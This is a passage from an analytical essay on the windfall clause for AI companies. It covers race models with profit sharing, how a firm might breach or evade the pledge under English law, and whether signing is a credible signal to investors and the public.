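An all-must-sign rule also gives every competitor a veto, including foreign labs and companies founded after the negotiations. The clause becomes more valuable as the number of firms grows, but unanimity becomes harder because a single holdout seems more likely. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them. They list commitment devices among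 the remedies that can help in some circumstances.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs choosing how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. If one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace, and the fall in the risk of catastrophe is 27% of what it would be under a rule binding all three. A profit pledge by one lab would not require even that lab to slow down.

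### Who gets the money, and what else firms could lose

The windfall clause of O'Keefe and colleagues pays the public, but sharing reduces the pressure to race most directly when the money goes to the losers. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses two players who must each decide whether to deploy a powerful AI before the other does. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *a*, the AI is safe and worth *V*, of which the second player gets a share *S*. Otherwise, there is a catastrophe and each player loses *D*.

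Tan assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys at the same level of safety. The catastrophe is then equally likely either way, so it cancels out of the decision however bad it would be. A player deploys once the AI's value exceeds:

*V* = *I* / (*a*(1 − 2*S*))

As the second player's share approaches half, this threshold becomes infinite and nobody has a reason to rush. Tan also calculates the share at which the players would wait as long as a planner looking after both of them would want:

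*S*\* = (1 − *a*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *a*)*D*)

If the AI has an 80% chance of being safe and a catastrophe would cost ten times as much as deployment, the critical share is 40%, and it rises toward 50% as the catastrophe gets worse.

Tan presents the windfall clause as a way to arrange such a share, but the effect depends heavily on who receives the money. Giving 40% to the rival makes the threshold five times as high as it would be without sharing. With Tan's payoffs, giving the same 40% to a charity that neither player cared about would raise the threshold by only two-thirds.

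Sharing profits also doesn't remove every motive for racing. Tan describes a "saviour premium", the extra incentive a player has to go first if it believes its AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a catastrophe would do harm equal to a hundred times the cost of deployment, and a lab thinks it is five percentage points more likely than its rival to avoid one. Going first is then worth at least five times the cost of deployment to that lab, even if the two would split the profits equally. Several AI companies say they are at the frontier for roughly this reason, and a pledge to share profits gives them little reason to slow down.

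Gan's model is more encouraging about firms that place no value on donations. In it, each lab has something of its own to lose in a catastrophe, besides its chance of winning the prize. Gan reduces the prize from half of the industry's eventual value to a quarter, with nobody receiving the difference. Because the labs then have less to win and just as much to lose, they cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to about 8%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 48.7%.

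In Bova and colleagues' model, the prize is all a firm has, which is why a worthless donation changes nothing there. Existing AI companies would keep valuable businesses after paying, so Gan's assumption seems more realistic on this point. But the pledge would have to be large, because if the rest of each lab's value stays the same, halving the prize's share of industry value means cutting the prize by two-thirds. The 75% is also an assumption that Gan takes from a published scenario, not an estimate.

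Even if the prize didn't depend on speed, the labs in Gan's model would face a 12% risk, compared with 6% under a common rule. Each lab considers only its own share of the danger it creates, not the share that falls on the others, and sharing the winnings doesn't change that.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about countries. It models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause, and finds that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. In some cases in the model, both states would prefer to pause together, but each fears that the other will race. A pledge would then reduce what a state loses by being overtaken, though the states would still need some reason to trust each other.

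### How bad a disaster would be, and for whom

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. If the disaster would kill everyone, a firm should see losing to a rival as much less bad, so its enmity should be low. Without any pledge, the risk in the worked example is 4.9% at an enmity of 0.1 and 41.7% at an enmity of 1. A pledge can help most when firms see losing the race as nearly as bad as a disaster, or don't take the danger very seriously.

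Fudenberg and Koh show that firms may also restrain themselves without sharing anything. If the danger is low, their two firms race. If it is high enough, each would rather slow down than risk ending both firms' profits, and racing at full speed is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A pledge might help move firms towards restraint in that middle range, depending on its design. If both firms gave away the same fraction of all their profits to causes they didn't value, every payoff would shrink in proportion and their choices would stay the same. Rates that rise with profits, as in O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule, would at least reduce the reward for pulling ahead.

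A disaster might instead mainly hurt the firm that caused it, through lawsuits or a ban on its product. That firm would then have its own reason to be careful, so sharing the prize would matter less. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experimental race of this sort, in which a setback wipes out only the company that took the risk and companies split the prize only if they tie. An experiment to test the windfall clause would need a disaster that hits everyone and a winner who has promised to share.

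Firms might also earn windfalls without any special danger, for example by selling reliable AI services for years. Bova and colleagues exclude this possibility, but it can change whether a firm wants to sign. If donation enmity is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the half pledge still benefits firms in the dangerous race, but in a perfectly safe one they lose more from it than they gain from the insurance. Under the model's payoffs, a firm would refuse to sign if it expected more than about 65% of windfalls to be of the safe kind.

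The most important assumption is that the winner pays. In the worked example, a firm that has already won safely gets 0.9 if it keeps its promise and 1 if it doesn't, however large its lead was. The runner-up can work this out during the race. Bova and colleagues reply that firms gain so much from a trusted clause that they have a powerful incentive to find ways to bind themselves, but a firm that has already won no longer has that incentive.

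## The view that the promise will be broken when it falls due

Some critics expect a firm with a windfall to outspend anyone who tries to enforce its pledge. Others think it could break the contract, pay whatever damages a court awards, and still have more money than if it had kept the pledge.

### Ten trillion dollars for lawyers

Jan Leike estimated the size of this imbalance in a 2020 critique, which Cullen O'Keefe posted in 2022 as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*. A signatory with annual profits of $11 trillion might spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for a single year. The drafters have to anticipate this long before anyone knows whether a windfall will come, and Leike thinks $10 million would be an extremely generous budget for them. The firm could then spend a million times as much as the drafters.

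The $10 trillion figure applies to Bostrom's original version, which caps the profits a firm keeps at $1 trillion. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule, a firm with $11 trillion in profits in their 2060 economy would owe about $1.7 trillion, which still leaves a ratio of 170,000 to one.

Leike looked for real legal battles in which one side outspent the other by a million to one and found none. When American states sued the big tobacco companies, which ended up owing $206 billion over 25 years, the states' legal fees came to more than $8 billion. At a million to one, the companies would have had only $8,000 to defend themselves. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's spent several million dollars suing two people over leaflets, and the two defendants spent about £30,000 over ten years. That ratio was below a thousand to one, yet the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the defendants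 hadn't had a fair trial. Leike concluded that there is no evidence the legal system would withstand a million-to-one difference in spending.

These cases show what two sides spent on the same lawsuit, whereas the million-to-one figure is the ratio of spending on a future lawsuit to the cost of writing the contract. The counterparty would have its own budget for that lawsuit. Richard Ngo pointed out to Leike that the people due to receive the money could also rationally spend trillions, if they could raise that much. Paolo Bova, who helped model the clause's effect on AI races, suggested that rich states might help, though he wasn't sure they would see it as a priority.

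Another commenter, Brad West, replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, because once both sides have excellent lawyers and all the evidence, the result depends mostly on the judge and the facts. This seems right for a dispute over an unpaid bill, since even the best lawyers will not convince a court that $5 trillion of audited profits is $500 billion. It is less reassuring about loopholes, because the firm needs only one and can pay people to search for years.

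O'Keefe was "not very sold" on the critique, partly for Bova's reasons. He would make the firm pay the legal fees of whoever tries to enforce the clause, although the counterparty might still have to fund the case until it won. He would also borrow standard terms from loan agreements, such as rules about the firm's accounts and where it is based. His "gold standard" is to turn the right to payment into a security that investors can trade. He didn't explain why this would help, but banks and pension funds that had bought part of the claim would have money at stake and their own lawyers. The public would get some cash early, but the investors would keep part of any windfall.

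### What an English court would award

John Bridge, a law student, concluded that a firm could make a binding promise quite easily, but that the courts might do very little if the firm broke it. In *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, he set out to examine the clause in seven legal systems, starting with England, where the AI company DeepMind is based and whose law businesses often choose for international contracts. He shelved the project in 2023.

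The usual remedy is damages, which should put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. The injured party can recover only losses that both sides could foresee when they signed, and that were "not unlikely" to follow from a breach. If a loss depends on something that might never have happened, the judge estimates the chance that it would have. A judge who considers that chance "remote speculation" awards nothing for the loss.

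Neither limit should matter much if the firm earns a windfall and then refuses to pay. Bridge accepts that a court would have little reason to doubt profits already in the accounts. He rules out a simple claim for an unpaid debt because the amount would be too speculative, but this seems too pessimistic once the year is over and the exact amount can be calculated from the schedule.

The main danger is therefore a breach shortly before the windfall. If the firm sells its most promising technology and another company earns the profits a year later, the counterparty would have to persuade a judge that a firm with ordinary profits had been about to earn more than 1% of world output. It would need the firm's private records to prove this, and the firm would dispute the claim.

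On this view, the pledge would be easy to break for the same reason it was cheap to sign, which is that a windfall seemed so improbable. If directors defended the pledge to shareholders by saying that a windfall was extremely unlikely, the firm's lawyers can quote them in court to argue against enforcing it.

Will Greenman, commenting on Bridge's work, worried that a court might value the pledge as of the day the firm signed it. In the earlier example of a $100 billion pledge, that value was $149 million. The firm could then wait for the windfall, breach the contract, pay $149 million and keep the other $99.85 billion. Greenman thought shareholders would probably force the firm to do this, by replacing the board if necessary.

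Bridge replied that English courts award damages for losses that both sides had in mind when they made the contract, and that a huge payment was the purpose of this one. English courts also normally value a loss at the date of the breach. Greenman agreed that this would work against a firm that earned the money and didn't pay. But he asked about a shareholder who privately believes that one of the firm's business units has a 30% chance of triggering the clause, and pushes the firm to sell that unit to a company that hasn't signed.

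If the clause would pay $100 billion, the public has lost a chance worth $30 billion. A judge who put the odds at 1% would award $1 billion, and one who thought the payout too speculative would award nothing. The counterparty can improve its position by first asking the court to enforce the contract, because the judge may then value the loss at a later date. If the windfall arrives before the case ends, the damages could be far larger.

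A court could avoid the problem of valuing the promise by ordering the firm to keep it, which lawyers call specific performance. But English judges can choose whether to make such an order, and they usually refuse if they think damages would be adequate, as they may well for a promise to pay money. They also refuse if the counterparty gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would make the firm break a contract with an innocent third party. This last rule is a particular problem because the sale that breaks the pledge may also prevent the court from undoing it.

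### Paying compared with breaching

Economists and lawyers use the term "efficient breach" for breaking a contract because paying damages is cheaper than performing it. The table gives the expected cost of refusing to pay. It uses the firm that owes $488 billion for 2060 and assumes a court fight would cost that firm $20 billion, including the other side's fees.

| Chance that the firm loses | Expected cost if the court awards the full sum | Expected cost if the court awards a tenth |
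|---|---|---|
| 10% | $69 billion | $25 billion |
| 50% | $264 billion | $44 billion |
| 90% | $459 billion | $64 billion |
| 100% | $508 billion | $69 billion |

If a court would award full damages, breaching saves the firm money unless its chance of losing exceeds about 96%. If the court would award only a tenth of that, breaching saves money even if the firm is certain to lose.

Part of this is true of any debt. Damages compensate the injured party and don't punish the other side, so a company that loses in court pays roughly what it owed plus legal costs. Companies still pay most of their bills because they would almost certainly lose in court and because suppliers, lenders and customers would notice a missed payment. Bridge acknowledges that he left out goodwill and the personal motives of staff and shareholders. If breaching would cost the firm another $100 billion in lost business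 and political trouble, it would save money only if its chance of losing in court were below about 75%.

The firm might also offer a settlement. If the counterparty has an even chance of winning the full amount at trial, it can expect to receive about $244 billion, while the firm can expect to spend $264 billion. Both would do better to settle for $250 billion, and the public would then get about half of what the firm promised.

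### Moving the money out of reach

A signatory might also try to avoid ever owing anything, for example by reporting its profits in a subsidiary or sister company that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the parent company sign and would count the profits of all its subsidiaries worldwide. Accounting rules already require a parent to include the earnings of companies it majority-owns.

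This doesn't cover a separate company with the same shareholders. In his post on English law, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, Bridge describes a firm that transfers the rights to its AI to such a company and then rents them back at an enormous price. The firm's profits fall to zero, and the shareholders collect the windfall through the other company.

American law would help because it implies a duty of good faith into contracts between businesses. English judges rarely do so, and the Court of Appeal has read even an explicit good-faith clause very narrowly. Bridge suggests stating the pledge's purpose at the start of the contract and listing specific things the firm may not do. The contract could also require the firm to give a day's notice before exchanging AI rights for another company's shares, so that the counterparty has time to ask a court to stop the deal. Or the parties could choose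 the law of a country that gives good faith more weight, such as Canada.

The firm might also pay out its cash as dividends before the counterparty can claim it. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a company can lawfully pay dividends only from what remains after its liabilities, and that a binding pledge is a liability. But if accountants consider the pledge too remote to record as a liability, as Ramiro's contacts suggested, the firm could pay out all its cash shortly before the windfall without breaking that rule.

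English law offers some protection against this. Clifford Chance's *An otherwise lawful dividend can be a transaction defrauding creditors* (2019) describes a company that had stopped trading but still faced one large liability of uncertain size when it paid its parent, Sequana, dividends of about €580 million. The Court of Appeal held that creditors could challenge an otherwise lawful dividend under section 423 of the Insolvency Act. According to Restructuring GlobalView's *Careful consideration can pay dividends* (2019), any "victim" of such a transaction can sue, even if the company isn't in insolvency proceedings. The counterparty would still have to prove that the firm meant to harm its claim, which would be harder with an AI firm that pays dividends every year than it was with a company that had stopped trading.

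The firm could also sell its AI to a company that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues think this would usually be a bad deal for shareholders, because the sale price counts as profit and the clause applies to it. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion and the clause takes two-thirds, leaving shareholders with $1 trillion. If the firm sells it for $2.4 trillion, the clause takes two-thirds of that too, and shareholders get only $800 billion.

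That calculation assumes the clause takes the same share of the sale price as of the later profits. Under the published schedule, a firm in the 2060 economy that sold a business for $1 trillion and had no other profits would owe only about $7 billion, because it would still be in the 1% bracket. A buyer might well pay $1 trillion for a small chance of earning $5 trillion a year.

The calculation also assumes that the money passes through the firm. In Greenman's example, the buyer pays in its own shares, which go straight to the seller's shareholders. If those shares are worth $2.4 trillion and the clause doesn't apply to them, the shareholders have more than doubled their money. Bridge mentions a similar three-way deal, in which the buyer pays the firm slightly less than the amount that would trigger the clause and gives the rest directly to the firm's shareholders.

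Section 423 might let a court undo some of these deals. The UK Supreme Court explains in *El-Husseiny and another v Invest Bank PSC* (2025) that the section applies when a debtor tries to defeat a claim by giving something away or selling it for too little. The court held that it also applies when a debtor has a company he owns transfer its assets (discussed by the law firm CMS in *Supreme Court hands down judgment confirming wide scope of s423*). A parent company that signed the pledge would probably now find it harder to escape it by having a subsidiary that didn't sign give the technology away.

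The counterparty would still have to show that the buyer paid too little, which is difficult if the judge doesn't believe that a windfall was coming. The law also protects people who later acquire the technology in good faith.

### A firm that can weaken the courts

All of this assumes that the courts still work. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a firm with a windfall would be one of the most powerful actors in the world and might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with broad jurisdiction and a good record of enforcement. They would also consider giving the counterparty access to any AI that would help the firm in litigation, since the counterparty might not be able to buy equally good legal advice elsewhere. They admit that one contract can't guarantee the rule of law.

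A government might also legally release the firm from its pledge. Bridge notes that the British Parliament could declare the contract unlawful or take the firm's assets for the state. He adds that if many AI firms publicly adopted the clause, the UK competition authority could decide that they were restricting competition, which would void the pledges. The government might prefer to tax the windfall itself, and the firm might accept a fine in exchange for never having to pay the counterparty again. Bridge thinks this is unlikely, but a firm and its government could both gain from ending a pledge whose beneficiaries mostly live abroad.

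### Experts and shares

The contract could have a panel of experts in AI, economics and law, rather than a judge, settle disputes about damages. English courts rarely overturn such panels' decisions. But the firm would push for sceptics on the panel, and even good forecasters disagree widely about AI. The firm would also know more about its own prospects than the panel, so it could breach whenever it thought the panel's estimate was too low.

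The contract could also state that a windfall is not remote speculation, to stop the firm from arguing otherwise in court. Bridge thinks a court would probably refuse to enforce this. English law doesn't allow penalties out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest, and the resulting damages might look like such a penalty. A board that wants to call the pledge almost free will also be reluctant to sign a statement that a windfall is a realistic prospect.

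Giving the counterparty shares looks more promising. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest share options or contingent convertible bonds (loans that turn into shares if a stated event occurs). Larks, the former equity analyst, objected that paying in shares is financially much the same as paying in cash. A firm that has to hand over $1 billion of new shares can spend $1 billion buying back old ones, which leaves it in the same position as if it had paid cash.

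The legal difference is larger. English courts often order a company to hand over shares that the claimant can't buy elsewhere, because money is a poor substitute for them. Publicly traded shares wouldn't qualify, so a public company would have to create a class of shares with special rights. The counterparty might also gain a shareholder's right to sue over unfair treatment, which Bridge thinks could help against deals that move money to the other owners.

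O'Keefe later said that the best version was probably to issue "super-junior" shares at signing and hold them in trust. Such shares are last in line for the company's money. They might, for example, pay nothing until annual profits pass 1% of world output, and then a fifth of everything above that. They would be worth very little at first, so the firm could afford to give them away. A later board could not withhold the shares when the windfall came, because they would already be in the trust.

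The board could still try to reduce the value of those shares. Larks imagined a start-up whose pledge covers only the shares that exist when it signs. The founders raise money and pay staff with new shares that are exempt, until the pledge covers only about 1% of the company. They then buy back the original shares. To prevent this, the trust's claim has to apply to all the company's profits, including those that would otherwise go to new investors. Those investors may then prefer a rival that hasn't signed. Even with such a claim, the board could sell the technology cheaply and leave the trust with shares in an empty company.

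Creating the shares usually requires the existing owners' consent. Under the default English rules, creating a new class of shares and waiving the other shareholders' right to buy them first requires three-quarters of the votes. DeepMind could get this approval easily because Alphabet owns all of it. For other companies, Bridge recommends approaching founders before they bring in many investors. He also considers a contract that falls back on cash if the shares cannot be issued, but a judge might then decide that cash is an adequate substitute even if they can be.

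### Who would sue

A pledge to "humanity" might leave billions of people each with a tiny claim, which O'Keefe considers the worst arrangement for enforcement. Class actions could help, but he prefers one or a few recipients, because a body owed the whole $488 billion has good reason to pay for a lawsuit.

A single recipient is also easier to capture or buy off. If it is a charity, usually only a state attorney general can sue its managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore borrow the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's proposal that a charity's founding documents should give an outside organisation the right to monitor its managers and sue them. They suggest this as a check on how the charity spends the windfall. The same right could also cover a failure to collect it, so that managers who accepted less than the firm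 owed would risk a lawsuit.

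## The view that a cheap pledge proves little or makes the race worse

Other critics are willing to assume a firm with a windfall would pay what it owes, but they object to what the pledge does before then. Some think signing such a cheap promise reveals almost nothing about a firm. Others think the promise could make AI companies race harder, or send investors to rivals that haven't signed.

### A costly signal at a low price

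O'Keefe and colleagues describe signing as a "convincing, costly signal" that a firm intends to develop AI ethically. Critics had dismissed AI companies' published principles as "ethics washing", and a binding contract would be harder to dismiss. But O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that directors can lawfully sign, and will want to, because the expected cost is very low.

A promise can cost little today and still be ruinous if it falls due. But signing it works as a signal only if signing is harder for firms that would fake it. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on companies' environmental ratings, applies this test to green promises. Shutting down a coal boiler passes because a press office can't fake it, while publishing a net-zero pledge fails because any company can do it, whatever its record. When a firm signs a windfall clause, it looks more like the net-zero pledge,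 although a court might enforce it later.

Researchers who study how states reassure each other also distinguish costs by when they arise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could accept a "sunk cost" now, whatever it does later, or "tie its hands", so that it bears a cost only if it breaks its word. A windfall clause ties a firm's hands, because damages and bad publicity follow only if the firm refuses to pay.

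Patell and Guest doubt that either method works well for a state that is about to become far more powerful. An aggressive state would willingly accept a sunk cost and wait. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial beside the gains from AI, and the state's leaders may be replaced or may want different things once they have the power. A company with a windfall would be much less powerful than such a state, but its penalties could also shrink relative to its profits.

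A third option is a cost that the signatory pays at the start and recovers by keeping its word. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) tested this and three other kinds of signal in experiments. All four could make a promise more credible when the costs were high, but only the recoverable cost did so when they were low. An AI company could put money in escrow when it signs and get it back once it has paid what it owes. The deposit would have to be very large to change the company's incentives much, since $10 billion is only about 2% of the $488 billion a company could owe for a single year.

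### Which firms would sign

Firms differ in how likely they think a windfall is and how much they want to share it. Suppose that signing the earlier pledge, to pay $100 billion once, brings any firm $500 million of goodwill. Doubters see a 1% chance of a windfall twenty years from now, and believers see a 10% chance ten years from now. A selfish firm counts the whole payment as a loss, while a generous firm values a donated dollar at 90 cents and so counts only a tenth. Every firm expects to pay if the pledge falls due.

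| Firm | Expected cost of signing, as the firm sees it | Does it sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish doubter | $149 million | Yes |
| Generous doubter | $15 million | Yes |
| Selfish believer | $3.9 billion | No |
| Generous believer | $386 million | Yes |

Only those who expect extreme profits and want to keep them refuse to sign. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a signer expects such profits and is willing to share them, or doubts they will come and so expects to give up almost nothing.

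If nine in ten firms are selfish, and half of both the selfish and the generous firms are believers, 55% of firms would sign, and fewer than one in five of those signatories would be generous. If the firms are also right about their own prospects, most of the likely winners would not sign, and the signatories would have only 18% of the total chance of a windfall.

O'Keefe and colleagues called a signature mild evidence against an approaching windfall. They were addressing a different concern, that signing would look like a boast about becoming a "colossal" company and attract hostile politicians. Their answer may reassure a nervous firm, but it is bad news for a public that wants the likely winners to sign.

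Asking for a bigger pledge doesn't solve the problem. With $500 million of goodwill on offer, the generous believer drops out once the pledge exceeds about $130 billion, while the selfish doubter would still sign one of up to about $336 billion. A cash gift made today would better separate generous firms from selfish ones. Giving away $1 billion costs a selfish firm the full amount whatever it believes about AI, but a generous firm counts it as a loss of only $100 million, so only generous firms would make the gift for $500 million of goodwill. However, the gift wouldn't commit any firm to sharing a windfall later.

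Signing would be better evidence of generosity if outsiders already knew what the firm believed. O'Keefe and colleagues note that prominent technology entrepreneurs have spoken openly about AI that could bring extreme benefits. If a company raises money on that prospect and then signs, it is probably a believer, and the only believer who signs in the table is generous. But this inference holds only if the company expects to pay. A selfish believer that thought it could escape the pledge for $5 billion would put its expected cost at $193 million and sign too.

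In this example, a refusal is more informative than a signature, because only selfish believers refuse. A refusal might put off recruits but encourage investors, who could take it as a sign that management expects a windfall.

The more a firm gains by signing, the less its signature reveals about its motives. If goodwill were worth $4 billion, all four firms would sign. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model a general version of this problem, in which people differ in both their natural behaviour and their ability to game the signal. As the stakes rise, their actions reveal more about their skill at gaming and less about their natural behaviour. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, similarly find that rewards for good deeds create doubt about why people do them. Because cheaper recruitment and friendlier governments give firms good reason to sign,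 others have good reason to discount the signature.

In 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies, published a statement that companies should deliver value to all their stakeholders, not only shareholders. Signing it cost companies almost nothing. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2024) found no evidence that the signatories did this before or after signing. The signatories also broke environmental and labour laws more than comparable companies did. However, they had better social and environmental ratings than other companies and were slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Nobody could sue over the statement, so this is better evidence about who signs such promises than about what a binding contract would do.

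### Money for the chief executive's causes

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (Larks, 2023) argues that a pledge would make firms race harder. A chief executive normally has free use of very little of a company's profit. The board oversees dividends and large acquisitions, and everyone expects other spending to increase profit. A founder might own 10% of the company, and a hired chief executive usually owns much less. If a windfall clause sends half the profits to good causes and management chooses the causes, management controls a fortune that would otherwise have gone to shareholders.

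The chief executive couldn't spend this money on personal luxuries, but Larks thinks a fund restricted to philanthropy is roughly as good as personal wealth for very rich people with strong political interests. "The benefit of all humanity" is too vague to rule out many uses of the money, and the intended beneficiaries are unlikely to sue. The shareholders who lose the money include pension funds and anyone with an index fund. Larks suggests that a clause at its highest rates could therefore produce the largest concentration of wealth in history.

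In the comments, Ben West summarised the argument with an example that Larks accepted. Without a clause, a chief executive who owns 10% of the firm gets 10% of the profits to spend on anything. With a clause that takes half the profits, he gets 5% to spend on anything and directs another 50% to charity. He is better off under the clause if he values a dollar of charity at more than ten cents of his own money. The threshold depends on the fraction of the firm he owns, whatever percentage the clause takes. With a 2% stake, it would be two cents.

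Winning then becomes more attractive and losing becomes worse. The heads of rival firms probably own shares in many companies through their retirement savings, so they would normally profit a little from a competitor's success. Under the clause, some of that money would go to the winner's favourite causes instead. Technology executives often disagree bitterly about politics, and Larks thinks many of them would care more about keeping trillions of dollars from an ideological opponent than from ordinary investors.

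The model in which pledges make firms more careful assumes that the loser values the winner's donations. If the loser thinks the winner's causes are worthless, the half pledge in the earlier two-firm example raises the risk of disaster from 22.9% to 31.8%, instead of lowering it to 13.2% as it does when both firms value the causes.

Misha Yagudin asked whether the board could oversee the donations. Larks expected this to help only a little. A board might stop the chief executive from spending everything on yachts, but it would probably let him choose between an opera house and a civil liberties group. Many technology founders also have shares with extra votes, or boards full of friends. Yagudin questioned how widely shareholders' influence is spread, since a few index-fund managers control large blocks of shares. In reply to another commenter, Larks argued that share ownership is unequal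 but far less concentrated than if the chief executive controlled the windfall.

West suggested letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would remove much of the chief executive's extra reason to win, but pointed out that the clause would then do less. A shareholder who already gives $1 million a year to charity could direct $1 million of windfall money there instead and keep their own money.

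West's stronger objection was that O'Keefe and colleagues never proposed giving the money to the chief executive. The distribution systems they sketch use trusts that the AI company doesn't control. Larks replied that he was criticising how firms had tried to adopt the clause in practice. He knew of no firm that had made such a pledge and set up a binding trust, and he expected management to have a lot of influence over any trust it created.

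West seems right about the proposal, and Larks's worry about how firms might carry it out is reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that letting firms have some influence over the spending could help persuade them. In their 2060 example, controlling even 1% of the money would mean directing almost $5 billion a year.

Larks proposes naming the recipients in advance, ideally the same ones for every firm. He considers equal cash payments to everyone in the world, which might be hard to organise, and equal payments to all Americans, which would be easier but somewhat arbitrary. He also considers the US government and the United Nations, though he expects both to waste a lot of the money. With equal payments to everyone, a chief executive gains no political power from the windfall and has less to fear from a rival's victory.

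But this also removes a reason to sign. In West's example, the chief executive would give up half of his 10% and have no say over where the other money went. The version of the clause that is safest during a race may therefore be the one chief executives like least. Larks's objection is weaker against founders who promise to give away their own fortunes, as Anthropic's have, because they could already spend that money as they liked.

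### Investors who prefer firms that haven't signed

O'Keefe and colleagues take seriously the possibility that a pledge would drive investors away. If two companies have equal prospects but only one must give away part of its windfall, the other can offer a higher return. The more responsible company might then struggle to raise money, making a less responsible one more likely to win the race.

The size of this disadvantage depends on how much of the company's value comes from a possible windfall. If half of it does, a pledge of 9.8% of windfall profits lowers the share price by 4.9%, and the company has to sell about 5% more shares to raise the same amount. A 50% pledge lowers the price by 25%, and the company has to sell a third more shares. If 1% of its value comes from a possible windfall, even a 50% pledge lowers the price by only 0.5%.

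New investors wouldn't necessarily lose anything, because they could pay less for shares in a company that had signed the pledge. The existing owners would bear the cost by giving up more of the company each time it raised money. This could be a serious handicap for an AI company that needs a lot of new capital for computing power.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a company could pay the public in shares and let new investors buy preferred shares with a stronger claim on the windfall. Ranking ahead of the public wouldn't alone help new investors much, because priority matters most when there isn't enough money for everyone, and a company with a windfall has plenty. New investors care about how much of the windfall they will get.

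The preferred shares solve the problem only if they are exempt from the pledge. Suppose new investors own 20% of the company that earns $5 trillion in 2060. With the exemption, they receive the full $1 trillion. The other owners pay the whole $488 billion and keep $3.51 trillion, compared with $3.61 trillion if everyone had shared the cost. The company can then raise money on normal terms, but the exemption also lets founders dilute the pledge in the way Larks described.

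### Innovation and moral licensing

A pledge could also lead a firm to drop useful projects, as in Larks's example of the 20% return. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a pledge affects only very unlikely profits, which make up little of a signatory's value today. Even at the top rate, the firm keeps half of each extra dollar before tax. Their reply holds while a windfall is remote, but the disincentive grows as a windfall becomes more likely, when the company may be deciding on its largest investments.

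They defend some loss of innovation by pointing to the risks of AI and by arguing that the public has already helped to pay for the technology through basic research and the education of engineers. The public's contribution is a fair reason for it to share in the profits, but it doesn't make up for useful products that nobody develops. As for the risks, a firm would owe the same amount on a trillion dollars earned by curing diseases as on a trillion earned by something dangerous, so the clause may slow both kinds of work but doesn't steer firms away from the dangerous kind.

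Larks noticed another problem, which he considered trivial and easy to fix. The clause counts profits before tax, and American companies can usually deduct donations only up to 10% of their income. If a government responded to advanced AI with a 60% profits tax and kept that limit, a firm in the pledge's top bracket would owe $1.04 in tax and donations on each extra dollar it earned. Basing the pledge on profits after tax would prevent this.

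One can consistently worry that the same pledge will make companies race harder and that it will make them invest too little, because the two worries concern different people. A chief executive who controls the donations may be more eager to win, while shareholders may be less willing to pay for the attempt. The effect on the race would then depend partly on who controls the company. A founder with most of the votes could keep spending over other shareholders' objections.

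Moral licensing is the tendency to feel freer to behave badly after doing something good. A company that has promised to share its windfall might feel less obliged to test its products carefully, or might use the pledge to deflect criticism. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that many policies are worth pursuing despite this risk, and that outside groups should keep pressuring signatories.

That is reasonable, but they don't estimate how large the effect might be. A cheap pledge seems especially prone to this problem, because the firm can feel virtuous from the day it signs, while the public may never receive anything. If a signatory skipped even one important safety test as a result, the harm could easily exceed the $149 million that the pledge in the earlier example was worth.

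### If investors ignore the windfall, or price it

Most of these objections come from a dilemma over how investors value a remote windfall. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has pledged 9.8% of any windfall. If investors attribute 1% of its value to a possible windfall, the pledge lowers the company's value by about $1 billion. The company can afford to sign, but its managers have little reason to change their plans and outsiders learn little about its motives. If investors attribute half of its value to a possible windfall, the pledge costs existing shareholders $49 billion. The pledge is then no longer cheap, but it could influence decisions and would be better evidence of sincerity.

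*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) describes a similar problem with all the ways AI companies try to show good intentions. Companies can send signals that involve little sacrifice without changing their behaviour much, while signals that involve large sacrifices may be incompatible with competing successfully.

A pledge could escape this dilemma by being cheap when a company signs it and influential later. The company would sign while investors still ignore the windfall, and remain bound once they take it into account. Bova and colleagues suggest that firms might even find it reasonable to pledge the entire windfall while it looks remote, especially if this persuaded every firm to develop AI safely.

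But the pressure to escape the contract would start before any payment was due, perhaps years before. Once investors began to take the windfall seriously, the owners of the $1 trillion company would see $49 billion at stake and could press the board to renegotiate. A company that signed after its share price had begun to reflect the windfall would give better evidence of its intentions, but its shareholders would be much harder to persuade.

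## How remote the windfall is now, and what that does to the price

The less likely a windfall looks to a company's owners and managers, the less a pledge costs them. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues called windfall profits "unlikely, but not implausible" and found no firm that had ever earned them. None has since, but the largest profits have grown much faster than the world economy. Investors also now pay very high prices for AI companies that earn little or nothing.

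### Who has passed 0.1% of world output

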